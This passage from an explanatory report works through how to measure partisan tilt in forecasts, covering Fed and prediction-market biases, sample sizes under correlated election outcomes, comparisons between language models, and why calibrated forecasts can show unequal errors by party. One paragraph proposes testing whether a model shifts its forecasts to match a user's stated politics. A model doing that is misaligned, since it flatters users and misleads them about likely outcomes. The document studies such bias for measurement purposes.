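Forecasters who adjust slowly underestimate inflation while it is rising and overestimate it while it is falling. The 1973 oil shock came under Richard Nixon, and the staff badly underestimated inflation under him and Gerald Ford. They often overestimated it in the 1980s, after it had dropped, even though the presidents were Republicans. Slow adjustment could also explain some of the overestimates under Clinton.

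Carter's presidency is the best evidence against this explanation, because inflation rose but the staff rarely underestimated it. The party difference also remained when Gandrud and Grafström dropped any single Fed chairman. Dropping Alan Greenspan removes all of Clinton's presidency, which leaves Carter as the only Democrat. They also tried adding oil prices, productivity and armed conflicts, and describe the party result as robust. A partisan error seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

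Economists outside government may make similar errors. A 2025 study by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, cited in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026), found that Republican-affiliated professional forecasters made higher and less accurate growth forecasts when a Republican was president.

### Do traders bet on their own party?

People who trade on prediction markets lose money if they mistake their hopes for probabilities. This should reduce partisan errors, but traders are not representative of the population. On Kalshi in 2024, 86% of election traders were male and half were under 30.

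Crane and Strumpf tested whether the lopsided politics of Kalshi's traders distorted its prices, using anonymised trading records that Kalshi supplied for the month before the 2024 election. In their model, the distortion is the difference between the traders' politics and the voters', multiplied by how much traders' beliefs depend on their politics, with both weighted by money. There is therefore no distortion if beliefs don't depend on politics. Kalshi's trading volume came from areas that voted 28% Republican on average, compared with about 50% nationally. If Republicans put Donald Trump's chances 0.10 higher than Democrats did, his price would be about two points too low, since (0.28 − 0.50) × 0.10 = −0.022.

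Politics seems to have mattered mostly for casual traders. Those who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. For traders with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the direction of bets had no clear relationship to how their neighbourhoods voted.

A neighbourhood's vote is a poor measure of a trader's own politics, because a Trump supporter in Manhattan counts as mostly Democratic. This would make any link between politics and betting look weaker than it is. But it can't easily explain why the link was much weaker among frequent traders, since Crane and Strumpf measured everyone's politics the same way.

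Crane and Strumpf also had the registered party of traders on PredictIt, a smaller market, in 2016. Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump, and Republicans placed 58%. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, and Crane and Strumpf argue that the limit stopped profit-seeking traders from correcting everyone else. That is plausible, but party was also measured better on PredictIt than on Kalshi, which could account for some of the difference between the two markets.

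Deep into December 2020, PredictIt and similar markets still gave Joe Biden only a 90% chance of winning states that had already formally ratified his victory, according to Johnson's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* (2024). Trump's legal challenges don't explain these prices, because a successful challenge would have produced a narrow Trump victory, and most of the money against Biden in PredictIt's market on the winning margin was on Trump winning by at least 280 electoral votes. Johnson concludes that people were betting to express loyalty.

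A few rich traders can also move a price, regardless of what other traders believe. In 2024, one person used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. Polymarket's average price for Trump in the final month was 59.5%, about 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap came from the one trader. Betting on the 2026 midterms was concentrated too. By August, 1% of Polymarket's accounts controlled 68% of it, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

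### What one election can say about a market

In 2024, the markets gave Trump a better chance than the poll-based models did, and he won. Over the last month before the election, the markets that don't have PredictIt's tight betting limit had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 for the national race, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. Crane and Strumpf take this as evidence that the markets were accurate.

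But a market biased towards Trump would have done well too. A forecaster who always gave Trump a 60% chance would get a Brier score of 0.16 if he won and 0.36 if he lost, while one who always gave him 50% would get 0.25 either way. Scoring the forecasts every day for a month doesn't help, because every day's score uses the same result. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* makes the related objection that average daily Brier scores can reward a flaw in a model if it moves the forecast towards the eventual winner. The same problem affects the traders' profits. Crane and Strumpf report that the most active traders mostly backed Trump and had the highest returns, while one-time traders mostly backed Harris and had the lowest. But Trump's victory favoured the first group whether or not they had better information.

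Signed errors are no easier to interpret. Kalshi gave Harris an average chance of about 43% in the final month. She lost, so its signed error was +0.43. Andrew Wilson (2026) reports in *The House Won, Sort Of* that before the 2026 midterms, Kalshi gave the Democrats about a 93% chance of winning the House and 74% of winning the Senate. They won both, so the errors were −0.07 and −0.26. Any forecast short of certainty puts the winner's chance too low, so the sign of the error in a single contest depends only on who won.

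The individual races provide less evidence than their number suggests, because polls and markets can miss in the same direction across the country. Crane and Strumpf's comparison covers 56 state and district presidential contracts and 19 Senate races, but they all resolved on one election day. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) names one notable miss in the midterms, Democrat Annie Andrews's victory over Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. Both that surprise and the broader national result helped the left.

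### Calibration by party

Bellwether, a project by Andrew Hall and Elliot Paschal at Stanford, directly tests whether markets favour a party. Its *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* covers 6,810 election markets on Polymarket and Kalshi. It groups contracts by their implied probability of a Republican win and plots that probability against the share of races Republicans won. If Republicans win 50% of the races in which the market gave them a 40% chance, the point lies above the diagonal and the market underestimated them. In a tilt test, the market would have given the left-favoured outcome a probability of 0.60 when it happened half the time, so the tilt would be +0.10.

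The timing of the prices matters because prices taken after the polls close can reflect the result. Bellwether's *Political Prediction Markets Dataset* records each contract's party and uses the price at midnight UTC at the start of election day, which is the previous evening in the United States. Using prices from a fixed time before settlement could have favored one of the two exchanges, because they settle contracts at different speeds.

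The shape of the plot can help distinguish party bias from other errors. If a market overprices Democrats at every price level, the points will tend to lie above the diagonal. If its prices are too close to 50%, the points will lie below the diagonal for weak Republican candidates and above it for strong ones.

An average would mix up partisan bias and excessive caution. Suppose a market gives the favourite 80% in every safe seat when the true chance is 90%. If 70% of the seats are safely Republican and the rest safely Democratic, the tilt is 0.70 × 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.10 = +0.04, although the market makes the same error for both parties. Markets have been too cautious on distant questions. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* cites work by Page and Clemen on 1,787 Intrade markets, in which prices more than 100 days from expiry were off by 4.7 to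 10.9 points. Prices were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones.

Bellwether also regresses prediction errors on party and platform, and interprets a negative coefficient as a sign that the market gave the winner a lower probability. This interpretation needs care because one party may win more close races than the other, and a good market should give the winners of close races lower probabilities. The sample also covers few national elections. Kalshi could list election contracts only from October 2024, so its contracts on federal general elections come from 2024 and 2026, one good year for Republicans and one for Democrats. Bellwether updates its estimates automatically when elections resolve, so this limitation should slowly ease.

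A longer record is more informative because surprises in favour of each party have a chance to cancel. Crane and Strumpf summarise a 2026 study by Zitzewitz of prediction-market returns from 1880 to 2025, which found no evidence that markets overpriced either left-leaning or right-leaning candidates. Zitzewitz's data don't identify individual traders, so they can't show why prices had no overall bias, and a long-run average could hide biases in particular years or on particular exchanges. Still, the study is the best reason to think that any political tilt in election markets is usually small.

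### Using a market to judge a language model

Instead of waiting for outcomes, a researcher can compare a language model's forecasts with a reference forecast, such as a market price. If p is the model's side-coded forecast, m the market's and y the outcome, then

average of (p − y) = average of (p − m) + average of (m − y)

The model's tilt is its average difference from the market plus the market's own tilt. The difference is available immediately and is much less noisy than the tilt, because it doesn't depend on who wins. But it measures political bias only if the market's tilt is close to zero. Suppose a model gives left-favoured outcomes an average probability 0.03 higher than the market does. If the market has no tilt, the model's tilt is +0.03. If the market underrates the left by 0.05, the model's tilt is −0.02, which means it favours the right. A model that copies the market will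 show no difference, however biased the market is.

The choice of market can also reverse the apparent bias. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, Harris's average chance was about 40.5% on Polymarket and 47% on PredictIt. A model that gave her 45% would have looked left-leaning next to Polymarket and right-leaning next to PredictIt. Even a single exchange may not give a clear probability. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports Clinton and Huang's finding that the prices of Harris and Trump contracts did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election.

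Heavily traded markets on elections a few days away are probably the safest reference. Small markets can be much worse. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts in 2024 attracted only $236,000 in total and had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of the same districts. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the midterm race and beat them only as election day approached.

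Crowd forecasts from sites such as Metaculus avoid some of the problems with money, but they may be biased if most forecasters share a party. Averaging Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts separately would correct for an unbalanced crowd, but not for an error that both sides share.

A researcher could estimate the market's tilt from the same resolved questions used to test the model, but this doesn't make the problem easier, because the same surprises affect both sets of errors. With few elections, it is safer to report only the difference between the model and a particular market, for example that the model is three points more favourable to the left, and leave open which of them is biased.

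## How many questions are needed when outcomes move together

Luck can give an unbiased model a tilt. If a model correctly gives each of 50 Democrats a 50% chance and 30 of them win, its tilt is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. If the races were unrelated, 30 or more of the Democrats would win about one time in ten. Luck averages out over enough questions, but much more slowly if the same surprise affects many of them.

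### If every question were independent

If n questions resolve independently, the standard error of the tilt is √(V / n), where V is the variance of the signed errors. The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average, and the standard error is the typical gap between the measured tilt and the true one.

Researchers usually call a result significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone produces such a result only 5% of the time. They also want a good chance of noticing a tilt that really exists. This chance is the study's power, and the usual target is 80%. A study reaches it if the true tilt is another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so the smallest tilt b that it can reliably detect is

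b = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V / n)

Solving for n gives the number of questions:

n = 2.80² × V / b² = 7.84 × V / b²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same kind of formula for the difference between two models' benchmark scores.

The Brier score equals V plus the square of the tilt, so it approximates V well when the tilt is small. A tilt of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. Spiro's three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, so 0.18 is a reasonable figure for an ordinary model. The Metaculus community scored 0.10 on the questions without suspected leakage.

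| True tilt | Independent questions needed, Brier score 0.18 | Independent questions needed, Brier score 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 560 | 310 |
| 0.03 | 1,570 | 870 |
| 0.02 | 3,530 | 1,960 |
| 0.01 | 14,110 | 7,840 |

Detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many questions. Testing an accurate forecaster takes fewer, but choosing easy questions to get a low Brier score would undermine the test, because near-certain outcomes leave little room for political error.

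Existing question sets are small by this standard. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions, a number set by the Metaculus tournament that supplied them. If all 202 had been political, and a model had a Brier score of 0.18 on them, researchers could reliably detect a tilt no smaller than 0.084. Spiro's 568 questions would be enough to detect a tilt of 0.05, but many are about technology or health.

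Asking a model the same question repeatedly hardly helps. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of the same small forecasting model differed by 0.06 on average. If those differences follow a bell curve, randomness in the model's answers accounts for about 0.003 of the 0.18 variance, or less than 2%. Nearly all the rest comes from the outcomes, and repetition can't reduce it because each question has only one outcome.

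Finding no significant tilt doesn't show that a model is neutral, because the study may have been too small to detect one. A government agency that wants evidence of neutrality would have to choose a limit in advance and test whether the tilt is within it. (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits to test whether a model's behaviour has changed.) If a model has no tilt, showing that its tilt is within 0.03 of zero takes about 1,710 independent questions at the same power and significance level, slightly more than detecting a tilt of 0.03.

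### Questions that share a surprise

Political questions are rarely independent, since a party that does better than expected in one state usually does so in others.

Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and the signed errors on any two questions in a group have correlation r. If the errors were independent, their sum would have variance mV. Correlation adds rV for every pairing of one question with another, and there are m(m − 1) of those, counting each pair in both orders. The variance of the sum is therefore

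mV + m(m − 1)rV = mV × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It is how many times more questions a researcher needs to get the same precision as with independent questions. Dividing the actual number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would provide as much information.

With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Detecting a tilt of 0.03 therefore takes about 4,550 questions, rather than the 1,570 needed if outcomes were independent. A researcher who collected 1,570 would have the equivalent of about 540 independent questions.

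A correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published an estimate for models' political forecasts. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports that correlations within a teaching programme or clinical site typically range from 0.01 to 0.10 in medical education. But even a correlation of 0.01 matters in large groups. In groups of 200, it gives a design effect of 2.99, slightly worse than the example above. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that ignoring large groups can lead to enormous mistakes.

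Research on language models already has this problem. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias models' judgements, collected 8,387 bias scores from only 63 test items. Scores on the same item had a correlation of 0.066, so the full set carried about as much information as 870 independent scores. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error, so the effective sample size was about a ninth of the apparent one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

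Asking each question in both directions to cancel yes-bias doesn't increase the number of outcomes. If a model forecasts 500 races once from the Democrat's side and once from the Republican's, it makes 1,000 forecasts about only 500 outcomes. The researcher should average each pair and count at most 500 questions.

### Four elections, however many races

The design effect keeps growing as a group gets larger, so beyond some point extra races from the same election add almost nothing. Suppose each election has a common surprise that shifts all the side-coded errors up or down together, typically by s. With T elections and N races in each, the variance of the measured tilt is

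s² / T + (V − s²) / (T × N)

Adding more races shrinks only the second term. With four elections and a common error of 0.06, the first term is 0.0036 / 4 = 0.0009, so the standard error can't fall below √0.0009 = 0.03.

| Races per election | Total races | Standard error if races were independent | Actual standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 34 |
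| 50 | 200 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 101 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 182 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 198 |

The correlation between two races in the same election is only 0.0036 / 0.18 = 0.02, but it sharply limits how much extra races help. Going from 2,000 races to 20,000 across the same four elections adds the equivalent of only 16 independent questions. The smallest tilt a researcher can reliably detect with four elections is about 2.8 × 0.03 = 0.084, and this is optimistic because it assumes the researcher knows how much elections vary.

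A common error of 0.06 is also an assumption, but a reasonable one. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about each candidate's vote share has a standard deviation of four points, and one party does two points better than expected everywhere. In a race forecast as tied, that party's true chance of winning was 69%, not 50%. If three races in ten are close to tied and the rest are safe, the average error is about 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.06. Two-point surprises do happen. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) note in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* that Donald Trump beat the forecasts by about that much in 2016.

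The best evidence on shared errors comes from polls. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the pollsters' stated margins implied. The stated 95% intervals contained the true result for only 73% of Senate polls.

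Much of the extra error was common to all the polls of a race. On average, this shared error was 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for state-level presidential races. Averaging more polls doesn't reduce it, because different pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people and make similar guesses about who will vote. When polls in a state overestimated the Republican candidate for one office, they also tended to overestimate the Republican candidate for another, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50.

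Yet over the whole period the polls' errors centred on zero, favouring neither party. A model that relies on the polls will make errors in the same direction across many races in one year, and possibly in the opposite direction two years later. Someone who tested it in only one of those years could easily mistake the polling error for political bias in the model.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) derive a version of the variance formula above for the share of states a forecaster calls correctly. They also calculate that someone who picks the right president 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a person tossing a coin.

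State results help less than one might hope. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections using FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, then compared that model's state-by-state Brier scores with those of four other forecasts. Reliably telling the true model from a rival took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, depending on the rival. The simulation assumed that politics and the forecasts never changed, so real comparisons should take longer. These times are for differences in accuracy and don't apply directly to tilt, but tilt is slow to detect for the same reason.

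For tilt, the formula gives the number of elections needed even with unlimited races in each. With a common error of 0.06, detecting a tilt of 0.05 takes 12 elections and detecting one of 0.03 takes 32. The United States holds federal elections every two years, so 32 of them take more than 60 years. Researchers can't use old elections instead, because the model may have memorised the results. Developers replace most models long before even four new national elections have taken place, so researchers can't precisely estimate a single model's tilt in American elections.

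### More models, same surprises

Testing ten models provides less than ten times as much evidence as testing one, because all ten are scored on the same outcomes. A surprisingly good year for Republicans would raise every model's measured tilt.

Take three models whose tilts each have a standard error of 0.03. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, as Spiro's models' did, the standard error of the average tilt is

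0.03 × √[(1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3] = 0.028

With three independent estimates, it would have been 0.017. Adding more models with the same correlation could not lower it below 0.026.

Models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model trade with each other on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between one copy being wrong and another being wrong was 0.70. By the design effect formula, ten copies were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 1.4 independent forecasters. The effective number stayed close to 1.4 whether there were 5 copies or 40.

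Using different models helped somewhat. The correlation across four model families was 0.40, so ten models are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Unlike Spiro's signed errors, these errors record only whether an answer was right, so two random guessers would show no correlation. This makes the figures better evidence of shared beliefs. However, the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often models are wrong together. None of the questions concerned future events.

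Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains models to give answers that people or other models prefer. They found that the correlation was higher after this step than before it, by 0.24 for a small model and 0.28 for a larger one. If developers' preference data have a political slant, models from different companies could acquire the same one.

Other studies have found similar overlap on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, when judging text, provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another. More accurate models overlapped more, so this problem may get worse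 as forecasts improve.

Testing many models is still worthwhile for learning about each one. But when all the questions come from one election year, positive tilts in twenty models are not much stronger evidence of a general left-wing lean than positive tilts in two or three.

### Differences between models don't depend on outcomes

The shared outcomes are a nuisance when a researcher wants to know whether models are biased in general, but they make it very easy to compare two models. Let pA and pB be the two models' side-coded forecasts on the same question. The difference between their signed errors is

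(pA − y) − (pB − y) = pA − pB

The outcome y cancels when model B's tilt is subtracted from model A's, so the average difference in tilt over all the questions is model A's average forecast minus model B's. This difference is the same whoever wins, so a researcher can calculate it before any question resolves.

Suppose model A gives left-favoured outcomes an average probability of 0.54 and model B gives them 0.50.

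| Share of questions on which the left-favoured outcome occurs | Tilt of model A | Tilt of model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 50% | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 56% | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.04 |

Model A's forecasts are always four points more favourable to the left than model B's. The outcomes determine only where zero bias lies, and so whether A overrates the left, B underrates it, or both err in the same direction.

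Comparing the two forecasts without using the outcomes is much less noisy. If the gap between them varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10, its variance is 0.01, and detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0009, or about 90 independent questions instead of 1,570. A national polling miss no longer affects the result, but the gaps may still be correlated within a topic, for instance if one model has read more about a popular governor, so the design effect still applies.

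Repeated runs are useful when comparing two models, because randomness in the answers could then be more than half of the variance, up from under 2% when scoring against outcomes. Averaging ten runs of each model would reduce the number of questions needed from 90 to about 45. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks, where randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions does. On a coding test with 164 problems, comparing models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

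Brier scores don't have this convenient property. The difference between two squared errors is

(pA − y)² − (pB − y)² = pA² − pB² − 2y(pA − pB)

which still contains y. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate what this costs when comparing a model's Brier score with the market's. If the model's forecasts typically differ from the price by 0.15, showing that it beats the market by 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, and showing that it does so by 0.01 takes about 1,400. They assume that the markets are independent, so the real numbers would be higher for a set of election questions. A researcher might therefore need decades to learn which of two election forecasters is more accurate, but can learn today which one is more favourable to the left.

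The outcomes also cancel out when one model is compared under two conditions. A researcher could ask a model to forecast 100 open questions after the line "As a conservative Republican" and again after "As a progressive Democrat", then compare the averages. Any difference would be accommodation to the user's stated politics, and the researcher could measure it without waiting for the questions to resolve. Similar tests could vary the language of the prompt or switch the chatbot's memory on and off.

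None of these comparisons can reveal a bias that both sides share.

### Outcomes or market prices

A market price can take the place of the second model. The table compares three yardsticks, using the typical gaps assumed above.

| Model's forecast compared with | Variance per question | Independent questions needed to detect 0.03 | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.18 | 1,570 | The model overrates the left |
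| Market prices | 0.0225 | 200 | The model is more favourable to the left than the market |
| Another model | 0.01 | 90 | The model is more favourable to the left than the other model |

Scoring a model's forecasts against outcomes is noisier than scoring them against market prices, but it needs no reference forecast. If market prices lean toward one party, scoring against them shifts the model's measured bias toward the other party by the same amount, and adding questions won't remove this error.

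Whether outcomes or market prices are the better baseline for measuring a model's tilt depends on how many elections the researcher has. With 500 races from one election and a common error of 0.06, the tilt measured against outcomes has a standard error of about 0.063. The average gap between model and market on the same races has a standard error of less than 0.01 if the races are independent. So with one election, market prices are the better baseline unless the market's own tilt could plausibly be as large as 0.06. Heavily traded election markets probably have a smaller tilt than that, given their long record of favouring neither side. With several dozen elections, outcomes become the better baseline, because averaging across elections reduces the error from outcomes but not a constant tilt in the market.

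Both figures are worth reporting. If a model is 0.04 above the market and its tilt against outcomes is +0.01 with a standard error of 0.06, the difference from the market is well established, but the outcomes give almost no evidence about whether the model or the market is wrong.

### Grouping the errors and spreading the questions

A researcher who scores forecasts against outcomes should calculate clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. When the groups are the same size, this amounts to measuring how much the average error varies from group to group. For example, if a model forecasts 200 races in each of four elections and its tilts are +0.12, −0.04, +0.09 and −0.01, its overall tilt is +0.04.

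If the researcher treats all 800 races as independent, the standard error is √(0.18 / 800) = 0.015, and the tilt is 2.7 standard errors from zero, which looks like clear evidence of a left-wing bias. But the four averages have a standard deviation of 0.077, so the clustered standard error is 0.077 / √4 = 0.039. The tilt is then only about one standard error from zero, and a model with no bias could easily produce it.

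Clustering assumes that the groups are independent, so grouping races by state would not account for a surprise that affects the whole country. For elections, a group should contain everything that one country decides on one day. MacKinnon and colleagues also warn that the usual tests can find significant results far too often, and they recommend checking most results with the wild cluster bootstrap, a method based on simulated data. This problem is worse when there are few groups. With only four, the threshold for significance should be about 3.2 standard errors, not 1.96. Researchers should choose the groups before the questions resolve, so that they can't pick the grouping that gives the result they want.

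Having more groups helps far more than having more questions in each. Compare two ways of choosing 1,600 races, again with a common error of 0.06:

| Design | Standard error | Smallest tilt detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 elections with 400 races each | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| 40 elections with 40 races each | 0.014 | 0.040 |

Forty American elections would take 80 years, but forty elections in different countries might take only one or two. The same surprise can still affect many countries, for example if a recession turns voters against governments everywhere. Side coding then offers some protection, because the surprise hurts whichever side governs. If the set includes both left-wing and right-wing governments, the effects partly cancel.

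Questions about court rulings, legislation and economic figures add more groups, as long as they don't all depend on one president's popularity. Twelve monthly inflation figures from one country tend to move together, so they count as closer to one question than to twelve.

Spreading the questions across countries also changes what the tilt measures. A model may overrate the left in the United States and underrate it in Brazil, and an average over forty countries would hide both errors. Left and right also don't mean the same thing everywhere, so it's harder to code which side an outcome favors. A researcher who only cares about American politics can't make up for the shortage of American elections by adding foreign ones, unless there is reason to think the model's bias is similar abroad.

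## Why calibrated forecasts can still have unequal errors for left and right

After a set of political questions has resolved, a researcher can test the forecasts for bias in two ways. The first is to check whether they were calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened about 70% of the time. The second is to group the contests by winner and check that the forecaster's errors were no larger when the left won than when the right won. A forecaster with no political bias can be perfectly calibrated and still fail the second test.

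Suppose a forecaster answers 100 side-coded questions. The left has no chance on 50 of them, and the forecaster gives it a probability of 0. The left has a 60% chance on each of the other 50, and the forecaster gives it a probability of 0.6. The left wins 30 of those 50, as expected.

| Winner | Questions | Forecasts for the left | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 30 | 0.6 on all 30 | 0.40 |
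| Right | 70 | 0 on 50, 0.6 on 20 | 0.17 |

Every probability was correct, and the tilt is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Yet the miss, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, is 0.40 for the left's wins and 0.17 for the right's. Someone who compared only these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the forecaster underrates the left. The misses differ because the left was the underdog in this set, so all of its wins were at least a little surprising, while most of the right's were certain.

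### The dispute over criminal defendants

The same conflict caused a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that similar shares of the black and white defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend.

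Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that four quantities are tied together in any group:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here b is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend, and v is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. In the Broward County data that ProPublica used, b was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If v is 60% for both groups and the tool misses 40% of the reoffenders in each, the false positive rate must be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones. Moving the cutoff for "high risk" can't make both error rates equal across the groups as long as v stays equal.

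Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let u be the average score of the people who don't reoffend and w the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

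(1 − b) × u + b × w = b, which gives u / (1 − w) = b / (1 − b)

If u and w are the same in both groups, the left side of the last equation is the same too, so the groups must have equal base rates. The only exception is perfect prediction, where u = 0 and w = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to scores from any source, including human judgement.

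When base rates differ, equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration, according to the review of later work in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

### Candidates in place of defendants

The theorem applies to elections if candidates replace defendants, party replaces race, and winning replaces reoffending. Every two-party election then contributes one candidate to each group, and a forecast of p for the Democrat is a forecast of 1 − p for the Republican. If Democrats win a share q of the elections, the two base rates are q and 1 − q. The second and third conditions both become the requirement that the forecaster miss Democratic and Republican wins by the same average amount. A calibrated forecaster can meet this requirement only if each party wins half the elections or the forecasts are perfect.

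The same mathematics applies to political forecasts, but most of the moral reasons for wanting equal errors don't. A false alarm about a defendant can keep an innocent person in jail. A forecast that underestimates a candidate's chances might cost the campaign some donations, and one that underestimates inflation doesn't wrong anyone in particular. Many people also object to risk scores that use a defendant's race, but party is often the most useful thing to know about a candidate, so a forecaster who ignored it would do a poor job.

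It's disputed whether unequal errors are unfair, even when the predictions are about people. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The first room has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. The second has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. A predictor who reads out the labels is obviously fair. But among people whose coins land heads, the average predicted chance of heads is 0.69 in the first room and 0.52 in the second, even though half the coins land heads in both. Of eleven proposed statistical criteria of fairness, this predictor satisfies only calibration.

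*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes a related point about loans and bail. If one group contains more borderline cases than another, accurate risk estimates will produce different error rates for the two groups.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's probability comes from tossing that coin, whereas a defendant's comes from the records of other people. Judging somebody by what others did is open to its own moral objection, so equal error rates may still matter for most predictions about people. However, Viganò and colleagues say the distinction doesn't matter morally when the decision is only about coins. Bills and economic figures are like coins here because they have no right to be treated as individuals. Candidates are a harder case, but a tilt test is meant to find out whether a model's beliefs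 lean to one side, and whether a candidate has been wronged is irrelevant to that.

### How unequal the misses should be

The size of the difference can be worked out exactly. Let q be the base rate and V the variance of the forecasts (in the sample-size formulas, V was the variance of the errors). Among the questions on which a calibrated forecaster says p, the left wins a share p. The average forecast on the questions the left wins is therefore the average of p × p over the whole set, divided by q. The average of p² is q² + V, so

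average forecast when the left wins = (q² + V) / q = q + V / q

Among the same questions the right wins a share 1 − p, so

average forecast when the right wins = (q − q² − V) / (1 − q) = q − V / (1 − q)

In the example, q is 0.3 and V is 0.09, which gives 0.60 and 0.17. The miss is 1 minus the first figure when the left wins, and the second figure itself when the right wins. Both become simpler if we use the forecaster's Brier score, which for a calibrated forecaster is B = q(1 − q) − V:

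miss when the left wins = B / q

miss when the right wins = B / (1 − q)

The two misses, B / q and B / (1 − q), are equal only if q is one half or B is zero. In the example, q is 0.3 and the Brier score B is 0.12, so the misses are 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.40 and 0.12 / 0.7 = 0.17. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the same relationship as a ratio, in which the first miss is (1 − q) / q times as large as the second.

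This ratio can be large. In Khandoga and colleagues' study of the war in Ukraine, only 3 of the 65 markets on territorial control resolved "yes". A perfectly calibrated forecaster's average error would have been about 21 times as large for the captures as for the failures to capture.

An almost balanced question set can also mislead. If the left wins 45% of the time and the Brier score is 0.18, the average miss is 0.40 when the left wins and 0.33 when the right wins. On a balanced set, a tilt of about −0.036 would produce that difference, so an unbiased model would appear to favour the right by nearly four points.

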